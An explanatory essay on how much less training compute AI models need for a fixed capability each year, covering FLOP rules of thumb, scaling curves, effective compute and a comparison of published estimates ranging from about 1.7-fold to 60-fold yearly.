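# AI progress per unit of compute, and how much of it comes from better architectures

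## Compute, scaling curves and the argument in brief

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations involving billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are learned from text. Compute is the amount of arithmetic performed. AI models have improved partly because developers use more compute and partly because the same compute now gives better results. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a statistical analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. The largest training runs have also grown. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It is harder to establish why the same capability now takes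 less compute. Possible reasons include better architectures, meaning better designs for the network's computation, as well as better data and training methods.

### Counting FLOPs

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, although chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second. A machine that sustains $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of models, makes no adjustment for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

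Training compute is the total number of FLOPs spent to train a model. Inference compute is what the trained model then spends to produce an answer. Two rules of thumb give both from the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$ (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6ND, \qquad \text{inference compute per token} \approx 2N.$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the reasoning for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies an incoming value, and the network adds the product to a running sum. This takes two FLOP per parameter for each token and is nearly all the computation needed to generate text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with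 each intermediate value. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, estimates that each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The first rule, $6ND$, gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for training. The second, $2N$, gives $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per generated token, or $1.75 \times 10^{14}$ for a 500-token answer. The ratio of the two rules is $3D$, so training GPT-3 took as much arithmetic as generating 900 billion tokens, or 1.8 billion such answers.

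The rules are rough. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the training compute of DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) at $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, where $6ND$ gives $5.04 \times 10^{23}$, about an eighth less. An error of that size hardly matters when estimates of progress differ tenfold. Some omissions can matter more:

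- Attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates each token to the others in its context, costs extra. From the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the extra is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the width of the network, as a fraction of $2N$. They worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens and could ignore it. In a standard Transformer 10,000 units wide, it would equal the whole $2N$ at a context of 120,000 tokens.
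- In a mixture of experts, an architecture that sends each token through only some of its parameters, $N$ has to be the number of active parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters of which 10 billion are active costs about as much per token as a dense model of 10 billion.
- For small models, the layers that convert between words and numbers take up a larger share of the work. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving them out biases estimates at small sizes, though the correction vanishes as models grow.
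- Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from attempts at tasks, has its own bill. In the method that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines, the model generates an attempt ($2N$ per token), a reference copy evaluates it ($2N$) and the model trains on it ($6N$). That comes to about $10N$ for every token generated.

Many companies no longer publish $N$ and $D$. Analysts then estimate compute by multiplying the chip-days used by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50%. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days on V100 chips. Using a peak speed of $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second and an assumed 30% utilization, Epoch AI gets $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The result can be far off if the hardware and training time are themselves guesses.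 Epoch AI labels such estimates "speculative", meaning they could be too high or too low by a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 has this label.

### Loss, scores and the scaling curve

Pretraining loss is one of two common measures of what the compute achieved. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss measures how badly it does this on text held out from training. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69; at 37%, the loss would be about 1. Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives values for OpenAI's models, with GPT-3.5 at about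 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91.

Those numbers mean little unless we know what text they were measured on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase, and a model's loss on code doesn't directly measure its loss on novels. Dividing the same text into different tokens also rescales the loss. The measure also covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

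A benchmark score is the result on a fixed set of tasks, often the percentage of correct answers. It can reflect the effects of every stage of training. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. A benchmark stops being useful once most models score close to full marks, so a single one seldom covers many years. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on that index in September 2026 with a score of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

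A scaling curve connects training compute to loss, or to a score, for one fixed method. To draw one, researchers train many models of different sizes in the same way and record where each ends up. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss fell as a power of compute:

$$L \propto C^{-0.050}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million. Because the curve is so flat, small improvements in method are valuable. A change that lowers loss by 5% at equal compute does as much as multiplying the compute by 2.8.

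No such curve can go down forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that limit into their formula, which they fitted to more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the penalty for seeing only $D$ tokens. Compute is about $6ND$, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest at some balance between the two. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, so that a budget ten times as large would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for the same increase in budget.

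### Four ways to make AI better or cheaper

With a scaling curve in hand, it is fairly easy to separate the causes of progress that people often run together.

Using more compute improves the model by moving the developer further along the existing scaling curve, but it doesn't make the method more efficient. On a curve as flat as the one above, each additional FLOP improves the model less than the last.

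Cheaper hardware lowers the price of a FLOP but doesn't move the scaling curve, so it changes only quality per dollar. The same is true of using existing chips better. An engineer who raises utilization from 30% to 50% can train the same model with the same FLOPs in 40% less chip time. Prices are therefore poor evidence about quality per FLOP until someone removes the hardware effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a study by Gundlach and colleagues that does this. They used only open models, to limit the influence of competition on prices, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. This left an efficiency improvement of around threefold a year.

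A better architecture improves quality per FLOP by giving the model a different scaling curve, on which the same compute reaches a lower loss. The standard example is the move from LSTMs to Transformers in the late 2010s. LSTMs are networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running memory.

Better data and training methods also change quality per FLOP, without any change to the architecture. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as Gopher, another dense Transformer, but used 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, and by the $2N$ rule each token it generates takes a quarter as much compute. Filtering out poor text and choosing a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) are other improvements of this kind.

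Most published estimates do not separate architecture from data and training methods, so even a large estimate cannot be used to determine how much architecture contributed. Epoch AI calls the combined total "software progress". Many papers call it "algorithmic progress", which sounds as though it excludes data. Both terms cover anything that shifts the scaling curve toward less compute, and the size of that shift is the efficiency gain.

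### The argument

The case that better architectures are making AI more efficient, even as training runs grow, comes down to four premises.

1. *The training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time.* This would be false if the most economical model to reach a given score today needed as much compute as the most economical one years ago, once the count included any larger model whose outputs it learned from.
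2. *Better architectures cause the fall.* This would be false if an old architecture, given today's data and training methods, needed about as little compute as a new one.
3. *So each FLOP buys a better answer.* This would be false if newer models reached the old scores only by spending so much more inference compute on each answer that the saving disappeared.
4. *Frontier training compute rises all the same, without contradiction.* This would be false if the most capable models of successive years stopped needing more training compute than their predecessors, or if the rise and the fall turned out to concern the same quantity.

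The "so" in premise 3 skips a step. Premise 1 concerns the compute used to train a model, but answering also takes compute, and a model trained with little compute can still produce thousands of tokens of working before it replies. Premise 3 could also hold if premise 2 were false, because cleaner data can make each FLOP go further, but then the gain couldn't be credited to architecture.

On the fourth premise, suppose that reaching a certain score takes $10^{24}$ FLOP this year and a third of that next year, while the largest training run grows from $10^{25}$ to $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Developers then need less compute to match an old result, even as they use more to get a new one. We can't tell from spending in dollars whether frontier compute is rising. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute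 and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But that money also pays for answering users, and the number of FLOPs per dollar changes with the hardware.

Premise 2 is the easiest to test directly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. This design shows how new recipes perform on old data and how old recipes perform on new data. However, each recipe includes the optimizer and learning schedule as well as the architecture, so measuring the architecture's contribution alone would require varying these components separately.

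## What it means for answer quality per FLOP to rise

To say that one training recipe is three times as efficient as another, we need a result on which to compare them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. This method holds the result fixed and compares the FLOPs needed to reach it, so nobody has to decide how much better a score of 52% is than a score of 40%. Most estimates of software progress are based on this idea, although it works poorly in some common cases.

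### The efficiency gain and effective compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the idea a general form. Take two training methods, A and B, where a method is everything about training except the amount of compute. If A reaches some result with compute $C$, the efficiency gain of B over A is the number $f(C)$ for which B reaches the same result with $C/f(C)$. Writing $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the two scaling curves,

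$$S_B\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = S_A(C).$$

If A needs $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain score and B needs $10^{24}$, then $f(3 \times 10^{24}) = 3$. The gain is a function of compute because B may save a larger share of the compute at large scales than at small ones. A claim of a "threefold" gain is therefore incomplete without the compute or score at which it was measured.

The definition compares compute only where the two methods reach the same score, so the units of the score don't matter. This helps because equal gains in points can be very different improvements. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are five points. The first change removes 500 of every 501 errors, and the second removes 5 of every 11.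 At a fixed score, successive gains also multiply. If developers need a third of the compute after one year and half of that after another, the two-year gain is sixfold, whatever shape the curves have.

Method A has to be a fair baseline, though. Hernandez and Brown compared later image classifiers with AlexNet, from 2012, and found that by 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute to match it. But AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. They calculate that if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44, without any change to the later networks.

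We can also start from the new method's score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) take a model trained with compute $C$, add an improvement, and estimate the compute $C'$ that would have given the same score without it. The gain is $C'/C$. They express gains in compute so that they can compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. There is otherwise no obvious way to compare ten more points on a math test with 10% lower perplexity.

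The quantity $C'$ is called effective compute. It is the amount the old method would have needed to do what the new one did, so

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}.$$

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training took $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for GPT-2 and $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, which is roughly 11,000 times as much. If methods became three times as efficient each year for the four years between them, that contributes another factor of about 80, making GPT-4's effective compute roughly 900,000 times GPT-2's. The raw compute figures are estimates for the two models themselves, but the factor of 80 comes from applying a general trend to the years between them. Similarly, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a multiplier to convert training compute into effective compute in its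 model of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

Ho and colleagues build effective compute from its parts. They suppose that better methods make each parameter and each training token go further, at steady rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ per year. For a model of date $Y$, measured against a reference date $Y_0$, the usual $6ND$ becomes

$$C_{\text{eff}} \approx 6\,N_{\text{eff}}\,D_{\text{eff}} = 6ND\, e^{(\alpha' + \beta')(Y - Y_0)}.$$

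If effective parameters and effective data each double every two years, effective compute doubles every year. This version assumes the same multiplier for all models of the same date, whichever company trained them. Epoch AI has since called that assumption "clearly false", because some companies have better algorithms and data than others.

Researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where dividing by three means moving left by a fixed distance, a little under half the gap between one power of ten and the next. A method with the same threefold gain at every budget therefore shifts the whole scaling curve left without changing its shape. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives an example in dollars in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of some coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. After a twofold improvement,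 the same results cost $5 million and $50 million. Because his axis is dollars rather than compute, he can also count better chips among the things that shift the curve.

### Why score divided by FLOPs is a poor measure

Taken literally, "quality per FLOP" is a score divided by the number of FLOPs.

Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above $10^{24}$ FLOP. As an illustration, let an old method score exactly 40% at $10^{24}$ FLOP and gain 12 points with each further factor of ten:

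$$S_{\text{old}}(C) = 40 + 12 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{24}}\right).$$

If a new method has an efficiency gain of three at every budget, its score at budget $C$ equals the old method's score at $3C$. Its curve is higher by $12 \log_{10} 3$, or about 5.7 points, everywhere.

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Points per $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $10^{24}$ | 40% | 40 |
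| Old | $10^{25}$ | 52% | 5.2 |
| New | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 40% | 120 |
| New | $10^{24}$ | 45.7% | 45.7 |
| New | $10^{25}$ | 57.7% | 5.8 |

With the old method, using ten times as much compute produces a better model but cuts points per FLOP nearly eightfold. This happens even though the method is no worse, because the score rises with the logarithm of compute and so grows much more slowly than compute does. At a fixed $10^{24}$ FLOP, the new method raises the score only to about 46%, which looks like a modest 14% improvement in points per FLOP. The same shift of the curve also lets developers reach a 40% score with a third of the compute.

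Quality per FLOP falls as a developer uses more compute with the same method, and rises when a better method improves quality at a given amount of compute. A developer who adopts a better method and also uses more compute can easily end up with a lower ratio. The new method at $10^{25}$ FLOP yields about a seventh as many points per FLOP as the old one did at $10^{24}$, even though the model scores 18 points higher and the new method is better at every amount of compute.

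The points added by the next FLOP don't reflect the efficiency gain either. On these curves, an additional FLOP at budget $C$ adds $12/(C \ln 10)$ points with either method, so the new method scores higher but gains no more from each extra FLOP. The average score per FLOP also depends on where the score's zero is. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing gets 25%. If we count only points above guessing, the old method's tenfold increase in compute cuts this average by a factor of 5.6 instead of 7.7, but the efficiency gain is still three.

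The ratio of score to compute can be misleading. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2-70B used $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and scored 25%, no better than guessing. Llama 3.1-405B, released a year later, used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and scored 51%. Llama 2 still scored 23 times as many points per FLOP.

Comparing models at a fixed score is much more informative. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% with roughly $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about $10^{24}$. GPT-4's methods would presumably have needed even more compute to reach 42%, so DeepSeek's methods were at least twenty times as compute-efficient on this test. Davidson and colleagues often use a lower bound like this because published results seldom include two models with exactly the same score. The bound depends on a rough estimate of GPT-4's compute, and it reflects every difference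 between the two models, including training aimed at this kind of question.

I would not put much weight on the exact slope of 12 points either. It is based on models from many companies, so part of the rise may come from better methods in the models with more compute. The scaling curve for a single method could be flatter, and on a flatter curve the same error in the score means a larger error in compute. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 3.7 points for the score of DBRX, a model from Databricks. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, 3.7 points corresponds to a factor of two.

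### Where the definition runs into trouble

Sometimes the old method cannot reach the new result at all. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer always trains on 300 billion tokens, as DeepMind did with Gopher, and spends any extra compute on a larger network. The penalty for model size shrinks toward zero, but the penalty for limited data stays. With the fitted constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, the loss can never fall below

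$$E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.69 + \frac{410.7}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.941.$$

The same formula gives a loss of 1.993 for Gopher. A developer who balanced size and data properly could reach that loss with about a quarter of the compute, an efficiency gain of about four. The gain increases for lower target losses and grows without limit as the target approaches 1.941. For Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.937. No network could reach that loss with 300 billion tokens, however large it was, so the gain over always training on that amount can't be calculated. Gundlach and colleagues treat such cases as undefined, or informally as requiring "infinite" compute. The gap between 1.937 and 1.941 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the constants, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

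An infinite gain is not much use to a forecaster, but leaving such cases out would miss some of the most important progress. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of AI progress than the efficiency gains they could measure. Similarly, Patel and Han say that better language model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping big training runs stable. A design that prevents a large run from failing may save no FLOPs at scores developers could already reach.

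Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, causes the opposite problem. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing result without making a better result possible. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the BERT language model's performance using 3% of BERT's training compute. Ignoring the lost performance, that is about a 33-fold gain in compute efficiency. But DistilBERT requires a trained BERT, and the two together took more compute than BERT alone. It would be wrong to multiply the compute of the next frontier run by 33, because there is no larger model to distill.

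Efficiency gains are also hard to measure on a saturated benchmark. Once both methods score 100%, their scores are consistent with any gain. Estimates become unreliable well before that point. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models the best attainable score as an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute, which levels off at the top. The logistic is a simple curve of this kind. If its slope at the midpoint is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, overestimating a score of 50% by one point raises the implied compute by about 21%. At 97%, the same error raises it about sevenfold. A threefold efficiency gain adds 5.7 points at 50% but only 0.6 points at 97%, which is little more than one question on a 200-question test.

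Scores at the bottom of the curve are also a poor measure of efficiency. Epoch AI found that most models below $10^{24}$ FLOP were close to guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they failed to understand the format of the questions. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 14%. A small change that taught such a model to answer in the right format could look like a large gain in scientific ability per FLOP. Only the middle of a benchmark's range measures efficiency well, and models can pass through it quickly. Hernandez and Brown noted that machines took 15 years to match people on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

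Under this definition, any route to a higher score counts, including training aimed at the benchmark. In the extreme case, a small model that had memorized the answers would show an enormous efficiency gain. Less extreme versions are common and often legitimate. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences. This extra training used about 0.3% of the original training compute. They found a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions, more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks, and none on many others. Users want models that follow instructions, so I don't think we should dismiss the 3,900-fold figure. But InstructGPT was clearly not as capable in general as a GPT-3 trained with 3,900 times the compute.

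The gain is therefore always specific to a particular test. Zhang and colleagues compared thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks and estimated the best scores that developers could get from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of the six, the limits they fitted to earlier models also held quite well for later ones. In math reasoning, the limit kept rising. Per unit of pretraining compute, models improved steadily in math but showed little sign of improvement on several other tests, though the limit would also look stable on a benchmark whose top scores had already levelled off.

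Averaging many benchmarks helps, but developers can aim at all the popular ones. Epoch AI guesses that this should make us only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks. Pretraining loss is harder to aim at, and Kaplan considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning. It is also a poor way to compare training data, since a model can do better on the held-out text simply because its training text was more like it. Patel and Han ran into this problem when they varied the data, and had to use benchmark scores instead.

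### When the curves are not parallel

So far the new method has had the same gain at every budget. If the curves have different slopes, the gain changes with compute, and for simple power laws we can see exactly how. Suppose the reducible part of the loss, the part above the floor $E$, is $aC^{-p}$ for the old method and $bC^{-q}$ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1 - p/q}.$$

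When $p = q$, the gain doesn't depend on $C$. With $p = 0.08$ and $q = 0.10$, the gain grows as $C^{0.2}$, so using a hundred times as much compute with the old method multiplies the gain by 2.5. The curves may also cross, in which case the new method needs more compute than the old one for small runs and less for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed the slope.

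This makes a company's yearly gain ambiguous. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the ambiguity with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the gain is $10^{26} / (3 \times 10^{25})$, or about 3.3. But the company could instead use its 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only $10^{25}$ FLOP. If matching that model with 2025 methods would take $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the gain is 2.5.

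Both calculations are correct and give a tenfold rise in effective compute, but they divide it differently. In one, better methods account for a factor of 3.3 and extra compute for a factor of 3. In the other, better methods account for a factor of 2.5 and extra compute for a factor of 4, because tripling the compute budget has a larger effect on the new, steeper curve. For estimating how much compute it would have taken to build the 2026 model a year earlier, the right factor is 3.3. Davidson wants to know how quickly AI could improve if researchers kept finding better methods but had no more compute, and the right factor for that question is 2.5.

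How fast efficiency appears to grow also depends on the old method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They estimate that the models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over ordinary dense Transformers stays at about a factor of two, because in this comparison the mixture of experts saves the same fraction of compute at every scale.

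## How fast compute at a fixed score has fallen

Most estimates of the yearly fall in compute come from models that developers trained for other reasons. An analyst collects each model's release date, score and estimated training compute, and looks for a trend. One common method follows the models that reach a given score with the least compute. Another fits a scaling law to all the models, assuming that methods improve steadily over time.

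### Following the models that need the least compute

This method has four steps:

1. Choose a score.
2. List the models that reach it in order of release, with the training compute of each.
3. Keep a model only if it used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.

If the line drops by $s$ powers of ten a year, the compute needed for that score falls by a factor of $10^s$ a year. A slope of 0.5 means roughly a threefold fall each year, and a slope of 1 means a tenfold fall. Analysts usually repeat the steps at several scores and take the mean or median slope.

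Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to train image classifiers to a single target, AlexNet's accuracy. It fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues note that Hernandez and Brown re-implemented the later networks, so they could measure the compute themselves. Analysts of today's largest models usually can't do that.

This method needs no formula for how scores rise with compute, but it discards most of the data, since only a few models set a new low. It is also more sensitive to underestimates of a model's compute than to overestimates. An underestimate is likely to make the model look like a record and pull the line down, while an overestimate usually drops it from the list, unless it was the first to reach the score.

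### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The statistical method starts from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets both penalties shrink over time. Without the floor $E$, which Ho and colleagues generally leave out because their data barely constrain it, the formula is

$$L = A N^{-\alpha} e^{-ut} + B D^{-\beta} e^{-vt},$$

where $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $u$ and $v$ are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two penalties.

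A computer searches for the constants that best match the recorded losses. Comparing models of different sizes from around the same time shows how much parameters and data help, while comparing similar-sized models from different times shows how much methods have improved.

The next step converts the yearly improvement into compute. Better methods shrink the data penalty at the rate $v$, and the developer could get the same effect by increasing data at the rate $v/\beta$. The data needed for a given loss therefore halves in a time

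$$T_D = \frac{\beta \ln 2}{v},$$

with a matching expression $T_N$ for parameters. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so the rates add, and the halving time for compute is $T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^{-1}$.

Erdil and Besiroglu developed this approach in 2022 for image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their 95% interval as 4 to 25 months. A nine-month halving time is a 2.5-fold fall each year, and the interval corresponds to yearly falls of 1.4-fold to eightfold, which includes the slower rate from Hernandez and Brown.

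Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered over 400 models from around 200 papers and found all the information they needed for 231 of the models. The scores measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection used for the same purpose. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. In the main analysis they used at most three models from any one paper, because near-identical models would make the answer look more certain than it was.

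The first version of the paper by Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The conference version kept a central estimate of about eight months but widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The conference abstract has this as a 90% interval, but Anson Ho, the lead author, later listed the same range as a 95% interval and explained that it came from updated data. The common shorthand that algorithms improve "threefold a year" comes from this paper and usually appears without the interval.

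The formula also assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions with exponents that differed between architectures or changed over time, and some of these predicted the left-out models almost as well. Their data don't clearly show whether methods improved equally at every scale or more for large models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured gain comes from improvements that favor large models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual time-trend model misspecified for that reason.

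Ho told MIT's computer science lab, CSAIL, that a lack of good data had made the model hard to fit, and that the study did not measure progress on tasks such as coding and math. Later estimates mostly use benchmark scores instead.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Epoch AI first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. It then related a model's capability $C$ to its training compute $F$ by

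$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained the models within each of its Llama families with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. Epoch AI used three such families, with four models in each, and got an average $k$ of 0.168. With $k$ fixed, it could calculate $b$ for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by

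$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

each year, which is the sixfold figure.

This estimate depends heavily on $k$, which affects it in two ways. If compute helps less than we thought, better methods must explain more of the rise in capability, so $b$ rises faster, and each unit of $b$ is also worth more compute. The original Llama models give a fivefold yearly fall (95% interval 2 to 10), Llama 2 gives fourfold (1 to 10, where 1 means no progress), and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold (7 to 50). Epoch AI is more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. I think the sixfold figure is therefore best read as four or five, unless the Llama 3.1 result is right.

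Epoch AI also estimated the yearly fall using other methods on the same kind of data. Tracking the models with the highest $b$ at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave a ninefold fall (range 3 to 40). A regression that estimated the effects of compute and time together gave a twentyfold fall (7 to 40). Epoch AI's version of the least-compute method gave about a tenfold fall, with individual estimates from 2 to 400.

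Aaron Scher reported a faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least compute, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He drew a separate trend line for the compute needed to reach each score from 5 to 60, in steps of five. On the median line, compute fell 16-fold a year. An average of the slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgment, gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

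I would put much more weight on 16 than on 60. The twelve lines had between two and eight models each, and their yearly factors ranged from 2 to about 30,000. The largest factor came from the line for a score of 45. Removing that one line lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median. Scher's overall estimate was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

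Scher's measure is also slightly different. It tracks what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match a score once somebody has reached it. They can do this partly by distilling the larger model that got there first. Catch-up helps predict how soon a small company could build today's best model, but it is less useful for judging how quickly better methods push the frontier forward. Epoch AI's main estimate leaves out models it knows to be distilled, although companies often don't disclose distillation.

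A comparison of two OpenAI models gives a lower rate. Released in 2025, gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did substantially better on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. This implied that compute efficiency rose two- to fivefold each year. Over five years, the total gain could be anywhere from 32-fold to about 3,000-fold.

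In February 2026 Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He said this number might change from day to day. He also cited a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of threefold, with a 95% interval from 2 to 40. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

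| Estimate | Models | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Least compute at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | Scaling law with time term | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time term | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
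| Epoch AI | Language models to 2025 | Slope from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× (95%, across families) |
| Epoch AI | Language models to 2025 | Least compute at a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× (range) |
| MIRI (Scher) | Language models, 2023–2025 | Least compute at a fixed score | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (80%, around his overall guess of 20×) |
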